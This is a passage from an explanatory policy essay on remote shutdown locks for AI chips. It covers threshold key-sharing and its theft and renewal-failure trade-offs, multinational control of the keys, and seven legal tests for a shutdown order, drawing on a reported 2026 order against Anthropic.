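Another version splits a single key into shares. Suppose the secret key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to use it. A straight line starts at height 7 and rises by 4 with each step. The first holder gets the height after one step, which is 11, the second gets 15, and the third gets 19. Any two holders can combine their numbers to work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can start at any height. A three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine. The holders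 shouldn't reassemble the key on one machine, where a thief could copy it. In better schemes, each holder produces part of a signature, and the whole key never exists in one place.

Either version makes theft much harder. Suppose each of five keys has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that exactly three are stolen is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. Adding the much smaller chances of four or five thefts gives about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key.

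The same arithmetic works against the honest owner when the holders must sign license renewals. Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance each week of failing to sign because of illness, a broken computer or a political quarrel.

| Signatures needed | Chance per year that thieves can sign | Chance per week that too few holders sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
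| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If three of the five holders had to approve each weekly renewal, the chance of missing at least one renewal a year would be about 6 percent. Requiring four of the five would protect much better against thieves, but would raise that chance to about 70 percent. Most missed renewals would not stop any chips if the holders renewed early, since they could try again the next day.

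Early renewal doesn't help if key holders refuse on purpose. If four of the five holders must sign each renewal, any two can stop every chip by not signing. If the chips ran until they received a disabling order, four holders would have to agree to stop them. A high threshold therefore protects owners from disabling orders, but with expiring licenses it lets a minority of holders stop the chips. A designer could require two signatures for a renewal and four for a disabling order, but then thieves would need only two keys to license smuggled chips.

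Internet engineers have used threshold approval for years. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, needs at least three of seven trusted keyholders at a ceremony to use the key that authenticates the top level of the internet's address system. In February 2020 it had to postpone a ceremony for several days because staff couldn't open a safe. The delay didn't affect internet users because the ceremonies produce signatures months ahead. A similar delay might disable chips that need weekly licenses and have none in reserve.

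The 0.12 percent figure depends on the thefts being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. The five holders might buy the same brand of secure hardware, run the same software or hire the same contractor. If there were also a 1 percent chance each year of a shared flaw exposing all five keys, the total chance of seizure would be about 1.1 percent, which is almost ten times as high but still below 5 percent.

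Legal pressure can also make key holders less independent. If Nvidia, the Commerce Department, an American court and two American universities held the five keys, the rule would protect well against thieves but rather little against the US government. A foreign buyer would reasonably treat the five keys as one independent key, or at most two.

### Keys held by several countries

Some proposals, such as Al Ramiah and colleagues' global regime, would therefore share the keys among governments. But Ansari expects many states to refuse.

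The reaction to the June order suggests that Ansari is right to worry. In India, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model businesses around the world had built their work on had vanished overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. The French legal scholar Théodore Christakis replied, in *The Anthropic episode*, that the order might have been misguided but should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but a company in Paris or Delhi lost the model regardless, and it would view a lock on its chips the same way.

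Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and an international agency each hold one key, and any three can order chips to stop. Chinese officials would notice that the others could shut down China's data centers without its consent. But if China could veto orders affecting chips on its territory, it could break the treaty and block the response. American officials would face the same choice about chips in the United States. Changing the number of keys required wouldn't remove this choice, because a government either can block the other signatories' orders against its own chips or can't.

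The designers can lower the stakes. Six-month licenses would give a government that had fallen out with the others time to negotiate or find other chips, but also time to finish a large training run. The treaty could let the joint body only slow the connections between chips, which would leave hospitals and banks their computing. Or the treaty could omit the lock and rely on inspectors to find violations and sanctions to punish them.

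Joint control looks more attractive to a middle-sized ally than to a great power. Britain can't turn off a model in California, and if it used American chips with a lock controlled by the United States, it would have no say over the lock either. Holding one of five keys would give it some say. The United States would be giving up sole control, so it has little reason to agree unless buyers refuse the chips on any other terms.

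Every signatory would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a sixth key for itself. China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard it would be to win that trust.

### Seven tests for a shutdown order

These tests come from the disputes over Revlon, Anthropic and the proposed laws. An order should have a clear legal basis and be proportionate, reversible and open to review. The owner should get notice, and compensation if the device is wrongly disabled. Officials shouldn't be able to use the power for purposes the legislature never approved.

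| Test | June order against Anthropic | AI Kill Switch Act | A lock in AI chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unpublished and doubtful | A statute, if it passes | A statute that names the power |
| Notice | The models were offline within hours | None required before an order | A warning before a license lapses, except in an emergency |
| Proportionality | Aimed at foreigners, hit everyone | Required | Checks and slowdowns before a full stop |
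| Review | Very limited | Reconsideration within days, then a court | A hearing before the lock, or soon after it in an emergency |
| Reversibility | Full, after 18 days | Company must preserve the model | A tested way to unlock thousands of chips |
| Compensation | None announced | None | Payment for wrongful locks |
| Limits on new uses | The order was itself a new use of export law | Secretary can widen which companies and models are covered | A fixed list of violations, which only legislators can extend |

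The bill does better than the June order on most of these tests, but it doesn't compensate a wrongly accused company for its losses. Compensation for wrongly locked chips might be cheap. If a regulator wrongly locked 9,900 chips out of a million for a week, and each would have rented for $2 an hour, the owners would lose about $3.3 million in rent. A fee of $3.33 on each of the million chips would cover that. Their customers' losses could be much larger, and somebody would have to decide how much of those to pay. Even partial compensation would give the regulator a reason to check its evidence before locking any chips.

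Limits on what the lock may be used for are harder to keep, as the spread of digital locks from films to printer cartridges suggests. A statute could confine the lock to illegally exported chips, but the next legislature could extend it to chips whose owners owe taxes. An expiry date would help a little, because the power would lapse unless legislators voted to renew it.
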